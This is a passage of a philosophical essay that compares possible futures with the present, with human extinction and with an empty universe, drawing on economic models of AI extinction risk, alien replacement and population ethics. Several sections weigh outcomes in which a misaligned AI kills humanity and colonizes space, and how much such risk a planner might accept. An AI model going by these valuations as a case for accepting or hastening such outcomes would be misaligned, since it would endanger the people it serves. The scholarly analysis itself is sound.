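One weakness is that people making the second decision would have years of experience with the treatment, so they would know much more about its dangers than anyone in the unpolluted world could. Bostrom and Ord assume from the start that the treatment is medically safe. They discuss a related reply, that people would have got used to the treatment by then, and think this difference is much too small to matter. That may be right for a well-tested medicine, but nobody can simply assume that a whole future is safe.

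Both tests also apply to a limited range of cases. They need a quantity that can go up or down by degrees, and Bostrom and Ord say that the verdict becomes less definite as the change gets larger, since a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Doubling the lifespan is already a large change, and most imagined futures differ from today in many ways at once. Sometimes the present is a local optimum. If equality matters, for example, making a person of average welfare either better or worse off reduces equality, which is a loss. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord missed a way of meeting its burden of proof, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

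The usual objection to the Indifferent World easily passes the test, which here concerns the number of beings whose rulers ignore their welfare. A critic who thinks it would be bad to have more such beings than today will almost certainly think it would be good to have fewer. She isn't attached to the present number, so her objection doesn't come from status quo bias, though it could be wrong for other reasons.

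### Is the present better than nothing?

A future that is better than the present could still be bad if the present is bad. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to judge whether today's world is good by adding up the welfare of humans, farmed animals and wild animals. They then extend the result to a future in which a civilization like ours colonizes space, but leave out digital minds.

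They think that average human welfare is probably positive. Most people in surveys say they are fairly happy, and one American study that asked people how they felt at random moments found an average of 65 out of 100. But they add that people may call a life worth living even when it contains more bad than good, and that the suffering of the worst off might be intense enough to outweigh everyone else's happiness.

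Animals make the total much harder to judge. There are three or four farmed land animals and about thirteen farmed fish for every human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living. There are also about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for every human. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die in pain soon after birth. If each of those short lives counted as much as a human one, humans would barely affect the total.

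The result therefore depends on how much a beetle counts compared with a person. Brauner and Grosse-Holz try two weights in a mathematical model. The future comes out positive when they weight each being by its number of neurons, because of all the happy people, but negative when they use the square root of that number, because of all the suffering wild animals.

A made-up case shows how a square root can do this. Suppose that a small animal has a millionth as many neurons as a human and that there are 100,000 such animals for each human. Each human life is worth +1, and each animal life is worth −1 before weighting. If we weight lives by neuron count, each animal counts for 0.000001 of a human, so the animals contribute −0.1 per human and the total is +0.9. If we weight them by the square root of neuron count, each animal counts for 0.001, so the animals contribute −100 and the total is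 −99.

Both weights seem reasonable guesses but have little other support, and the rest of the model is no more certain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in their figures for the moral weight of insects, the welfare of humans and insects, the future ratio of insects to people, and the chance that humanity will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. Changing any of these could flip the sign of the result again. The result also doesn't apply to the present world, because they expect animals to become less numerous relative to humans and factory farming to shrink or improve. A future that preserved today's proportions would presumably score worse.

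The value of the prolonged present could therefore be positive or negative. An argument that some future is good because it is better than the present also needs a separate argument that the present is good, and nobody has a very convincing one that takes insects into account.

### How much risk is it worth taking to leave the present behind?

Economists have used a version of the prolonged present to ask whether humanity should gamble on transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to adopt it. Without the AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever, with no risk of extinction. With it, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but the AI might turn out to be misaligned and kill everyone at once.

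In the option without AI, consumption continues its trend of growing 1.75% a year, so the world doesn't stay like the present for long. Consumption doubles about every forty years and is some 40 million times higher after a thousand. Very little of this growth affects the result, because the planner discounts future welfare, by 3% a year in the main example.

The value of consumption *C* is

*u*(*C*) = (*C*¹⁻ᶿ − 1) / (1 − θ)

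where *C* = 1 is bare subsistence, below which people die. The number θ measures how sharply the curve bends, which is to say how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *C*, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When θ is above 1, utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become.

Subsistence has a value of zero in this formula, and Growiec and Prettner give death the same value. Extinction therefore scores zero from the moment it happens. If *W*₀ is the total discounted value without AI and *W*_A the value with AI that goes well, the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner will accept is

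*p* = 1 − *W*₀ / *W*_A.

The answer changes greatly with θ. The third column below gives Growiec and Prettner's results for 3% discounting and 30% growth. These results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. The last column applies the same formula with today's consumption at 100 times subsistence.

| θ | Highest possible utility | Tolerable risk, as published | Tolerable risk if today is 100 times subsistence |
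|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No limit | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | No limit | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a curvature of 1.5 realistic, so their planner would build the AI only if the risk were below 0.28%. At that curvature, even growth of 40% a year would raise the tolerable risk only to 0.30%. Faster growth hardly matters because people today, with consumption at 47,000 times subsistence, already have more than 99.5% of the highest possible utility.

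That makes the starting point as important as the curvature. Moving subsistence closer to today's consumption raises the tolerable risk at θ = 1.5 more than twentyfold, since people then have more to gain from growth and less to lose by dying. This shift affects choices, unlike a mere change of zero on the utility scale, because it also changes the value of death relative to other outcomes. A ratio of 47,000 seems far too high for a planner concerned with the whole of humanity, since many people live not far above subsistence. The finding that a realistic planner would accept almost no risk is therefore less secure than it looks, although 6.2% is still well below some experts' estimates of the actual risk.

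Growiec and Prettner urge caution for other reasons. They take their values of θ from research on individuals, and in their formula θ determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Nobody knows whether the same number fits both. The results also depend heavily on the discount rate. With θ = 0.7, the planner would accept 30% growth even if it were certain to end in extinction about twenty years later.

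The model also cannot represent a fate worse than death. It counts only human consumption and assumes that this never falls below subsistence, so no life in it can be worth less than zero. Growiec and Prettner mention people suffering in a dystopia run by AI, but only as one of the things that might gradually raise the risk of extinction. If a misaligned AI would create something like the Malign World, the planner should accept less risk. For example, if that outcome were as bad as the good outcome is good, every maximum tolerable risk would halve. If the AI would create an Indifferent World with positive total welfare, a planner who counted everyone's welfare could accept more risk.

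So far we have assumed that the alternative to AI is safe. Growiec and Prettner note that a constant risk of extinction from other causes would work like a higher discount rate, as long as AI didn't affect that risk. If AI lowered it, for example by producing vaccines, developing AI would look like a better gamble, but AI might also raise it by helping people design pathogens. They think the danger from misaligned AI is far larger than any background risk AI could remove.

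Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from a much bleaker default. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He and Growiec and Prettner disagree partly about whose welfare counts. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and without superintelligence they will die even if humanity survives for ages. He cautions that the paper leaves out the impersonal aim of minimizing existential risk. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads him as mostly in favor of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

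Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where nobody can stop AI development, so a world without AI is no longer an option. They instead use a future in which AI is certain to go well as the baseline, and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to get it. With θ = 1, removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. With the same θ, a planner who could refuse AI would have accepted a risk of up to 45%. These results are consistent because risky AI can be better than slow growth without AI and still be much worse than safe AI.

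### How a mistake shows

A mistake in comparing a future with the present often becomes clear when the verdict on that future changes but the future itself does not. Suppose the present is worth −60 because of factory farms, and someone praises a future worth 20 as better than today. If the farms then close and the present rises to 40, that future is worse than today. Both comparisons are correct. But someone who used "better than today" to mean "good" would have to say that closing the farms had made a world three centuries away bad, even though nothing in it had changed.

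A critic may also count every sentient tool in the Indifferent World but ignore the farmed hens in ours, and so conclude that the rulers of that world have introduced a new kind of wrong. Asking her to describe the present by the same rules usually exposes the problem quickly. It also helps to ask her what people would have to do to keep the world as it is. If she can't say, she may be rejecting a future in favor of an impossible alternative.

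## Comparing a future with human extinction

Humanity could certainly die out, whereas nobody knows how to keep the world as it is. How low a standard "better than extinction" sets depends on whether "extinction" means the disaster that ends humanity or the state of the universe afterwards, and on who else lives in that universe. The claim that a future is better than extinction is easy to accept without argument because it sounds like the lowest standard a future could meet.

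### Dying out and having died out

Human extinction can mean either the process of dying out, which could take a week or a century, or the permanent state that follows. We make the same distinction between dying and being dead. Some people dread a painful death but don't mind the thought of no longer existing, while others mind both.

Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for humanity to die out in a way that caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people afterwards also matters. On equivalence views it doesn't, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. On further-loss views, the absence is also bad, because of everything it prevents. On pro-extinctionist views, the absence is better than humanity's continued existence, even if the process of dying out would be dreadful.

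Parfit compared peace with a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Suppose the deaths in the war that kills everyone mount steadily over a week. Equivalence theorists, people who agree with Parfit and pro-extinctionists will nearly all think things are getting worse until the last person dies. At that point, equivalence theorists think the badness stops growing, those who agree with Parfit think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think the situation improves.

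Suppose a superintelligent AI persuades everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and the last person dies in comfort about 120 years later. An equivalence theorist would not object. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, sees nothing bad in people freely choosing to be childless, even if humanity ends as a result. But the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". If the AI instead kills everyone with drones and engineered diseases, Narveson and Sidgwick can agree that something terrible has happened, though Sidgwick would think it far worse than Narveson would.

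Equivalence theorists would disagree among themselves about whether an instant, painless and unexpected extinction would be bad. Those who follow Epicurus think death can't harm the person who dies, so they would find nothing bad in it. The others would say it was bad because eight billion people had lost the rest of their lives.

The three positions can be far apart, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a violent extinction involves 8 units of suffering and a voluntary one involves none, leaving aside the years the victims lose. The equivalence theorist counts only the suffering. The totalist also counts the loss of the Prolonged Present, which is worth 40. The pro-extinctionist expects the human future to be worth −30 and so counts avoiding it as a gain.

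| Position | Violent extinction compared with survival | Voluntary extinction compared with survival |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | −8 | 0 |
| Further-loss (total view) | −48 | −40 |
| Pro-extinctionist | +22 | +30 |

The +22 only ranks the outcomes. Most pro-extinctionists think it would be wrong to kill people or make them suffer to bring extinction about. David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts extinction only if it comes from people choosing not to have children. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has the same position. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which has called for exterminating humanity with designer pathogens.

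Equivalence theorists can still think extinction would be worse than an ordinary catastrophe for the people who go through it. The last generation couldn't take comfort, as people do in hard times, in the thought that the world will go on. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would become despondent, and detached from much of what we value, if we knew that humanity was about to end. Benatar, who generally opposes having children, thinks the last people's lives might be so miserable that creating a few more people to keep them company could be justified.

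Carl Sagan counted the further losses in lives, calculating that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, with each person living a hundred years. But the losses need not be losses of welfare. Other writers mourn the unfinished work of science, the art that nobody will see, or the disappearance of the only beings we know of that act for moral reasons. Whether some of these losses occur depends on what comes after us. A happy successor species could make up for lost welfare, and a machine that felt nothing might still complete physics, but only someone who inherited our records could remember the dead.

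### The case for letting the asteroid hit

In 2021 the philosopher Roger Crisp asked whether you should deflect an asteroid that would otherwise remove any possibility of life on Earth. Deflecting it would allow enormous happiness but also enormous suffering, much of it in animals. To compare them, Crisp borrowed a test from the philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which God offers you the chance to live through every experience, pleasant and painful, that will ever occur if the asteroid misses. Crisp said he would turn the offer down.

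Crisp then considers one hour of torture by electric shock. He thinks it reasonable to believe that no amount of pleasure or other goods could make up for it. If that is right, letting the asteroid hit would have the best outcome. He claims only that extinction might be good, and that philosophers should pay the question more attention.

Lewis's test is not a very reliable guide. People who have never been tortured can't imagine it properly, and victims often find it impossible to convey, so we may be too willing to accept the offer. But we also have trouble imagining trillions of good days, and someone may refuse because so long a life terrifies them. These errors bias the answer in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

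The argument also depends heavily on the asteroid leaving Earth lifeless, which ends all animal suffering along with human suffering. A pandemic that spared the animals would not end their suffering, and the torture that Crisp describes could happen again if another species capable of it evolved. His argument supports the end of all life on Earth, which is much harder to bring about than human extinction.

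### Why extinction often counts as zero

Models of the long-term future often give extinction a value of zero. This makes sense if the model measures only the value that humanity affects through its choices, not all the value in the universe. After extinction, humanity no longer flourishes or makes choices, so it adds nothing more. Setting extinction at zero also makes the analysis much simpler. The modeller can still care about animals and aliens, as long as she counts our effects on them as part of what humanity adds.

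But "extinction" covers many outcomes, which differ even in their effects on humans. Suppose the Prolonged Present produces 0.04 units a year, as earlier in the running example. If people stopped having children and the population fell steadily to zero over 120 years, those years would be worth about 2.4 units. A violent extinction next week would be worth −8. If humanity carried on as it is for a million years and then died out painlessly, the total would be 40,000, or eighty times the value of the Indifferent World. So when Moorhouse and MacAskill put extinction at 0 on their scale, they must mean something like everyone painlessly ceasing to exist tomorrow.

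The difference between −8 and 2.4 hardly matters if the human future could be worth millions. Any successors to humanity matter much more, but writers differ on what they count as human. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, humanity would survive if a superintelligent AI killed us all and carried on. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for our species and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Two people who both want to prevent human extinction may therefore disagree about whether it would be a disaster for such descendants to replace us.

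### What would replace us

Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if humanity died out, the descendants of surviving animals might develop technology and colonize space in the hundreds of millions of years the Earth has left. Aliens might also settle the regions that we would have settled. If a misaligned AI had killed us, it would probably colonize space itself. The value of human survival is therefore

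value of survival = *V*_h − *q* × *V*_r

where *V*_h is the value of the human future, *V*_r is the value of the future that would replace it, and *q* is the probability that this replacement arises. One can also lower *q* to allow for a late start, because a civilization that sets out later will probably reach less of the universe.

A pessimist might expect the human future to be worth −10 and think that, if humanity went extinct, there would be an even chance of a replacement worth −30. For her, survival is worth −10 − 0.5 × (−30) = 5, so she should want humanity to survive even though she thinks its future is worse than an empty universe. An optimist might expect 10 from the human future and 4 from a replacement, which he also thinks has an even chance of appearing. For him, survival is worth 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8. If they had assumed that extinction would leave an empty universe, their answers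 would have been −10 and 10. Allowing for a replacement moves the pessimist's answer by 15 and changes its sign, but moves the optimist's by only 2.

The pessimist can therefore call the human future bad compared with an empty universe but good compared with extinction, which she values at −15.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this asymmetry to hold quite generally. They think the values we would hold after careful reflection depend partly on human culture and brain structure, so a human civilization is more likely than any other to share them. Someone who expects even humans to make a bad future should then expect others to make a worse one. Several people who read a draft disagreed, because they imagined that their considered values would not depend on being human. If they are right, the pessimist has no reason to expect a replacement worse than −10. With *V*_r at −10 and *q* at 0.5, survival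 is worth −5 and she should prefer extinction.

Her answer also depends on how much the replacement contains. Suppose the human future has 20 units of good and 30 of bad, and the replacement has 10 of good and 40 of bad. Both futures contain 50 units of things she cares about. But an alien civilization might fill much of space with things that mean nothing to her. If the replacement had the same proportions but only 40% of the volume, it would contain 4 units of good and 16 of bad, for a value of −12. Survival would then be worth −10 + 6 = −4. Survival has positive value only if the replacement has more than two-thirds of the original volume. Brauner and Grosse-Holz allow for this, and claim only that a pessimist should think less badly of survival than she did before.

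A strict negative utilitarian needs a higher *q* because she ignores the good in both futures. For her, survival with the original replacement is worth −30 + 0.5 × 40 = −10, and she should prefer survival only if the replacement is more than 75% likely.

### Would aliens do about as well?

A rough estimate of *q* for aliens relies on the self-indication assumption, which treats our own existence as evidence that the universe contains many observers. On this estimate, aliens will already have colonized 95% of the reachable universe, on average, by the time anyone from Earth arrives. Aliens would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5% if we never went, and the rest would stay empty. We can't affect the first 95%, so *q* is about 0.7 for the remaining 5%, provided that whoever settles a region first can hold it. Someone who rejects the self-indication assumption may expect far fewer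 aliens and a much lower *q*.

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out two hypotheses. The first is that spacefaring civilizations will claim most resources whether or not humanity creates one. The second is that a human spacefaring civilization would produce about as much value as the others. If both are true, then *q* is close to 1 and *V*_r is close to *V*_h, so human survival is worth almost nothing. Preventing extinction would then matter less, and ensuring that any civilization from Earth has good values would matter more.

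The main argument for the second hypothesis is that we don't know how having human ancestors instead of alien ones would affect what a civilization did with the stars. That is a fair reason to give the human and alien futures the same average value before we do anything. But we can influence only the human one. If both start at 10 and our efforts can raise the human future to 12, survival is worth 2 even when *q* is 1.

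Even if aliens would use the universe as well as humans would, a misaligned AI might not. The better aliens would use it, the worse it would be for a hostile AI from Earth to get there first. In a discussion of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring*, a reader asks whether "alignment" should then mean something other than agreement with human values. The reply is that an impartial person who values something only because humans value it should also value what aliens value.

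*Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* gives some odds, described there as off-the-cuff. Aliens with their own superintelligent AI would have roughly a 46% chance of producing a future that is at least "pretty good" and a 5% chance of a weak dystopia. A misaligned AI would have about a 90% chance of producing a "meh" future without consciousness and a 10% chance of a "meh" one with it. If these guesses are even roughly right, a human extinction that leaves the universe to aliens would be much better than one that leaves it to a misaligned AI.

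### Worse than leaving it to others, better than leaving it empty

In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, Neyman suggests that people who work on AI alignment, himself included, have not thought enough about whether an aligned AI would lead to a better world, by their own values, than a misaligned one. He also asks whether the world that a misaligned AI would create "rounds to zero".

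One commenter answers Neyman by comparing misaligned AI with two baselines. In the commenter's view, control by a misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilization from Earth, because aliens might use the resources instead. But it is considerably better than a universe in which nobody ever makes heavy use of those resources. These two judgments fit together if

*q* × *V*_aliens > *V*_AI > 0.

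If *q* is 0.7, an alien future is worth 10 and an AI future is worth 4, then leaving the universe to aliens has an expected value of 7. The AI future is therefore 3 worse than an Earth that sends out nobody, and 4 better than a universe that nobody uses. If there were no aliens, the AI future would be 4 better in both comparisons.

The commenter also offers numbers but stresses that they deserve little confidence. Leaving aside trade with other civilizations, human control might achieve about two-thirds of the value of a future run according to the commenter's own ideals, and AI control about a ninth. If *q* is 0.7, the ranking holds only if aliens would achieve at least 16% of that ideal. So the commenter can expect aliens to do much worse than humans and still prefer them to a misaligned AI.

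The commenter thinks that perhaps half of the value in the AI future would come from acausal trade, which means bargains between agents who can't communicate but can predict one another well enough for each to do something the other wants. Another participant is very uncertain, but guesses that a misaligned AI in control of the universe would have negative expected value, partly because they have some sympathy for suffering-focused ethics. They add that the AI might compete with better civilizations elsewhere for influence over vulnerable AIs. The first commenter replies that carrying out threats wastes resources, so trade should create more value than threats destroy.

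If the second participant is right, *V*_AI is below zero, and a misaligned AI would be worse than nobody as well as worse than aliens. Whether *V*_AI is below zero depends on what such an AI would create, and in particular on whether it would create anyone who suffers.

### Leaving the decision to later people

Someone who can't tell whether the human future will be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later whether to colonize space. If our descendants find that colonization would do more harm than good, they can stay on Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value. It exists only if later people would make a better decision than we could now and act on it. To decide well, they would need good values and a clear idea of what colonization would be like. If they decided against it, they might have to give up a great deal of money, and they would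 have to stop every group from leaving, since even one determined company could colonize space.

Option value also tends to exist where it is least useful. Rulers good enough to forgo colonizing space for moral reasons would probably colonize it fairly humanely. Indifferent or malign rulers would do the most damage, and they have no moral motive to hold back. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented values for colonization. They suppose an even chance that careful reflection would lead us to a suffering-focused view, and an even chance that good agents will rule instead of indifferent ones.

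| Moral view after reflection | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers who must colonize | Good rulers who can stay at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Balanced | −5 | 100 | 100 |

If the two questions are independent, the expected value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option adds 2.5, which isn't enough to make the expected value positive. If indifferent rulers also stayed at home whenever going would do harm, the expected value would be 25. So more than nine-tenths of the possible benefit lies in cases where the rulers are indifferent, which option value doesn't cover.

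In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a 90% chance that the value of the future falls between −0.9 and 0.9, and they find an option value of 0.07. If possible values formed a bell curve around zero, this would be about a third of the option value with descendants who always knew the right answer and could always act on it, which would be about 0.22.

The value of waiting depends on why someone is unsure about the future. Waiting is quite valuable if she trusts later people but doesn't know which moral view is right, because they may work it out. If she fears that they won't care about right and wrong, she gains nothing by waiting.

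The option to stay at home is even weaker if aliens might colonize space in our place. Suppose our descendants correctly judge that colonizing space would be worth −10. If they stay at home, there is an even chance that aliens will take the space and create a future worth −30, so staying is worth −15 and they ought to go. The option to stay is useful only if staying would lead to a better future than going.

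### Suffering that is already out there

The universe may already contain beings whose suffering our descendants could relieve. They might live on distant planets, or be of kinds we don't yet recognize as capable of suffering. If so, human extinction would leave them without that help, so even someone who cares only about reducing suffering could have a reason to want humanity to survive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate the size of this effect from what they call wild guesses. They give a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about. If it is, they suppose that a quarter of altruistic spending would go towards reducing existing harm. They also expect people to spend forty times as much on doing good as on deliberately doing harm. Of every 1,000 units spent on either, about 975 would go to good ends and 25 to bad ones. The expected spending on relief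 is 0.2 × 0.25 × 975, or about 49 units, compared with 25 units spent causing new suffering. If a unit of spending is equally effective at either, humanity would prevent about twice as much suffering as it caused. They call this an upper bound, because there might not be enough existing suffering for all that spending to relieve.

The estimate's 25 units of harm also exclude suffering that nobody intends, such as that of hens on factory farms or sentient tools in the Indifferent World. If this suffering were as bad as another 24 units of deliberate harm, it would cancel the whole benefit. The 1,000 units also exclude everything people spend on goals unrelated to anyone's welfare, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept could be most of people's spending.

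## Comparing a future with a universe that contains no one

Human extinction would leave behind animals, ruins and perhaps successors. An empty universe contains no one, but philosophers disagree about who counts as someone. Mogensen reports that many think all sentient beings, and only they, have moral status, where being sentient means being able to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Some would include any conscious being, even one to which nothing ever feels good or bad. Others think that having preferences is enough, even without consciousness. A minority give moral status to every living thing, including plants.

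Most philosophers would therefore say that a planet covered in forest, with no animals, contains no one whose interests matter, while a few would say it contains many such beings. The Mindless World of the running example may not be empty either. Its machines feel nothing, but if they want things, and if wanting is enough, then their interests matter too. Before comparing a future with an empty universe, we need to say whether that universe is empty of minds, of life or of everything. Knowing whether it has minds is enough if we care only about welfare, but if we also care about beauty, we need to know whether it has things like mountains.

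### Zero, or no value at all

On the total view, an empty universe has a value of zero, but averagism leaves its value undefined, since the average of no lives is zero divided by zero. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) leave empty worlds out of their comparisons in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* for this reason. An averagist can stipulate that an empty universe has a value of zero, which seems natural, but her theory gives her no reason to choose zero over any other number.

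A totalist who sets the empty universe at zero can still deny that enough slightly bad lives would make any future worse than nothing. Mogensen describes a version of the total view on which welfare has two parts, one for higher pleasures and one for lower ones. Each part is summed separately, and worlds are ranked by the higher total, with the lower total used only to break ties. One life at (1, 0) and a billion lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −1,000,000,000), which is better than the empty universe's (0, 0). The best human lives might therefore outweigh any number of factory-farmed chickens, if the chickens' lives are only barely not worth living. But if torture can push the higher total below zero, a future with one life at (−1, 0) and any number of pleasant lives at (0, 1) is worse than nothing.

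### Beauty with nobody to see it

An empty universe might also have positive value. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore describes two worlds. One has everything we most admire on Earth, from mountains and rivers to sunsets and stars, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human has ever seen or could ever see either. Moore thinks it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. He adds that we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful if we could bring about nothing of greater value.

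He was replying to Sidgwick, who thought it irrational to create natural beauty that no one could ever contemplate. Sidgwick agreed that beauty can be objective, but only in the sense that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He also accepted that people may devote themselves to making beautiful things without thinking about who will see them, but he denied that those things would be worth making if nobody could ever see them.

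Moore's example is hard to assess because picturing the two worlds is already a way of looking at them, and he fills the second with whatever disgusts us. Even if the beautiful world is better than the ugly one, it may not be good, since it might have no value and the ugly one negative value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore himself wrote later in the same book that beauty alone has little value and perhaps none, and by 1912 he held that everything good involves consciousness.

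Most unseen beauty also makes no difference to the comparison, because it would exist with or without inhabitants. If the stars are worth 20, they add 20 to both an empty universe and a populated one, so the difference between the two stays the same. The difference changes only if the inhabitants create or destroy beauty. If the rulers of the Indifferent World dismantled every star for materials, their world would be 480 better than an empty universe instead of 500.

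Moore also thought that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and this idea survives his change of mind. For example, admiring an imaginary landscape might be worth 2, and a real landscape that nobody sees might be worth nothing, but admiring the real one might be worth 7. Beauty would then add nothing to an empty universe but a good deal to a populated one. The same idea is a reply to Sidgwick's argument that pleasure must be the only good because a world without it would have no value. Pleasure could be necessary for anything to have value without being the only thing that has it.

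### When neither is better

Many people think that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but that creating a happy person makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry. Someone who accepts it should say that an empty universe and a world of happy people are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Mogensen takes from Broome an argument that adding a happy person can't leave the world exactly as good as it was. Suppose Ann could live at a welfare level of 5 or 6, with nobody else in existence. If each of these worlds were exactly as good as an empty universe, they would be exactly as good as each other. But they aren't, because the world where Ann's level is 6 is better for her and worse for nobody.

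It may seem to follow that any realistic future is worse than an empty universe, because the happy lives count for nothing and a few miserable ones count against it. Mogensen shows that this doesn't follow. A simplified version of his argument needs three worlds:

- an empty universe;
- a world where Ann and Carl both live at 1;
- a world where Ann lives at −1 and Carl at 5.

The empty universe isn't better than the second world, where both lives are good. The third world is better than the second, since Carl gains 4 and Ann loses only 2. If the empty universe were better than the third world, it would also be better than the second, which it isn't. So the empty universe isn't better than the third world, even though Ann's life there is bad.

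A suffering-focused critic can reject the claim that the third world is better than the second, because the change makes Ann's life not worth living in order to benefit Carl. Believers in the asymmetry who accept the claim will struggle to call any future better than an empty universe, even a future in which every life goes well, because happy lives can cancel out good things just as they cancel out bad ones. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

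### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar gives the empty universe an advantage over every populated one. His argument starts from four judgments about pain and pleasure.

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Suppose Carl's life would consist of a period of bliss worth 5 and a period of mild suffering worth −1. Benatar argues that if Carl never exists, the absence of suffering is good, and the absence of bliss is not bad because nobody is deprived of it. He concludes that it would be better for Carl never to exist. Since every life contains some suffering, he thinks the same is true for everyone, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

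Mogensen objects to the last step. Benatar assumes that something bad plus something neutral must add up to something bad, which believers in the procreation asymmetry have good reason to deny. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Benatar's own remarks. He says that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life of mild pleasure without pain, say one with a welfare level of 1 in each of two periods. But a life of 5 and then −1 seems better than a life of 1 and then 1, and if it is, it can't be worse than never existing. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that pain at one time can ever be worth accepting for greater happiness at another, though most people think it sometimes is, as when they climb a mountain for the view.

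The table is also open to question. If the absence of pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it, one might expect the absence of pain not to be good, because nobody feels relieved.

### Better for whom?

A world can be better overall without being better *for* anyone. This answers a more general objection, that an empty universe can't be better than anything because it contains nobody for whom it could be better. A totalist calls the Malign World 1,900 worse than an empty universe because of the suffering in it, not because anyone is better off in the empty one.

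The objection depends on an extra premise, the person-affecting restriction. In *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, Arrhenius (2015) defines it as the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. The principle is attractive because improvements that benefit nobody seem pointless. But if we also hold that existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, it follows that the Malign World is no worse than an empty universe, which is very hard to believe.

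One way out is existence comparativism, the view that existing *can* be better or worse for a person than never existing. Parfit and Broome worried that this leads to absurdity. If existing is better for Ann, it seems that never existing would have been worse for her, yet nothing can be worse for someone who never exists. In *Better to be than not to be?*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2012) reply that existing can be better for Ann without it being true that, had she never existed, this would have been worse for her. "Better for" is a relation between two outcomes and a person, and it holds only if all three exist. They support such comparisons with the fitting-attitudes analysis of value, on which the better of two things is roughly the one it is fitting to prefer. Someone who cares about Ann for her own sake can fittingly prefer that she exist.

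This seems logically right, but it has an awkward consequence for the restriction. If the Malign World comes about, an empty universe would be better for its victims, but if the empty universe comes about, there is nobody for whom it is better. Whether emptiness is better would then depend on which of the two came about, unless the restriction also covers people who exist only in the other outcome.

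There are several kinds of comparativism. Holtug (2001), in *On the value of coming into existence*, goes further than most and argues that there is an important sense in which *not* coming into existence can harm or benefit a person. Nebel's *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* explores a view on which a bad life is worse for someone than not existing, but a good life isn't better. Combined with a restriction that covers people in either outcome, the views have these implications:

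| View | A future of good lives only | A future of bad lives only |
|---|---|---|
| Comparativism | Can be better than an empty universe | Can be worse |
| Asymmetric comparativism | Not better | Can be worse |
| Noncomparativism | Not better | Not worse |

### Can any future beat an empty one?

Someone who drops the restriction still needs a reason to prefer an empty universe, and Knutsson distinguishes stronger and weaker ones. The strongest is that no world, not even a paradise, could be better than an empty one. The philosopher Christoph Fehige accepts this because he thinks that satisfying a desire is no better than never having had it, while frustrating one is bad. Under Lukas Gloor's theory of tranquilism, any experience that feels free of problems is perfect, so bliss is no better than dreamless sleep. A tranquilist can still prefer a populated world for its beauty or justice, because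 the theory covers only the value of experiences.

A weaker claim is that a future could in principle be better than an empty universe, but that ours almost certainly won't be, because it will soon contain suffering that nothing can make up for. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius couldn't see how any beauty or happiness could counterbalance the slow torment of a child. Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering, proposes that suffering is of this kind if the sufferer, while enduring it, would not agree to continue in return for anything later. Relying on the judgment of the person in agony seems humane, but the same person might say a year afterwards that it had been worth it, and it isn't obvious why the earlier judgment should always take priority.

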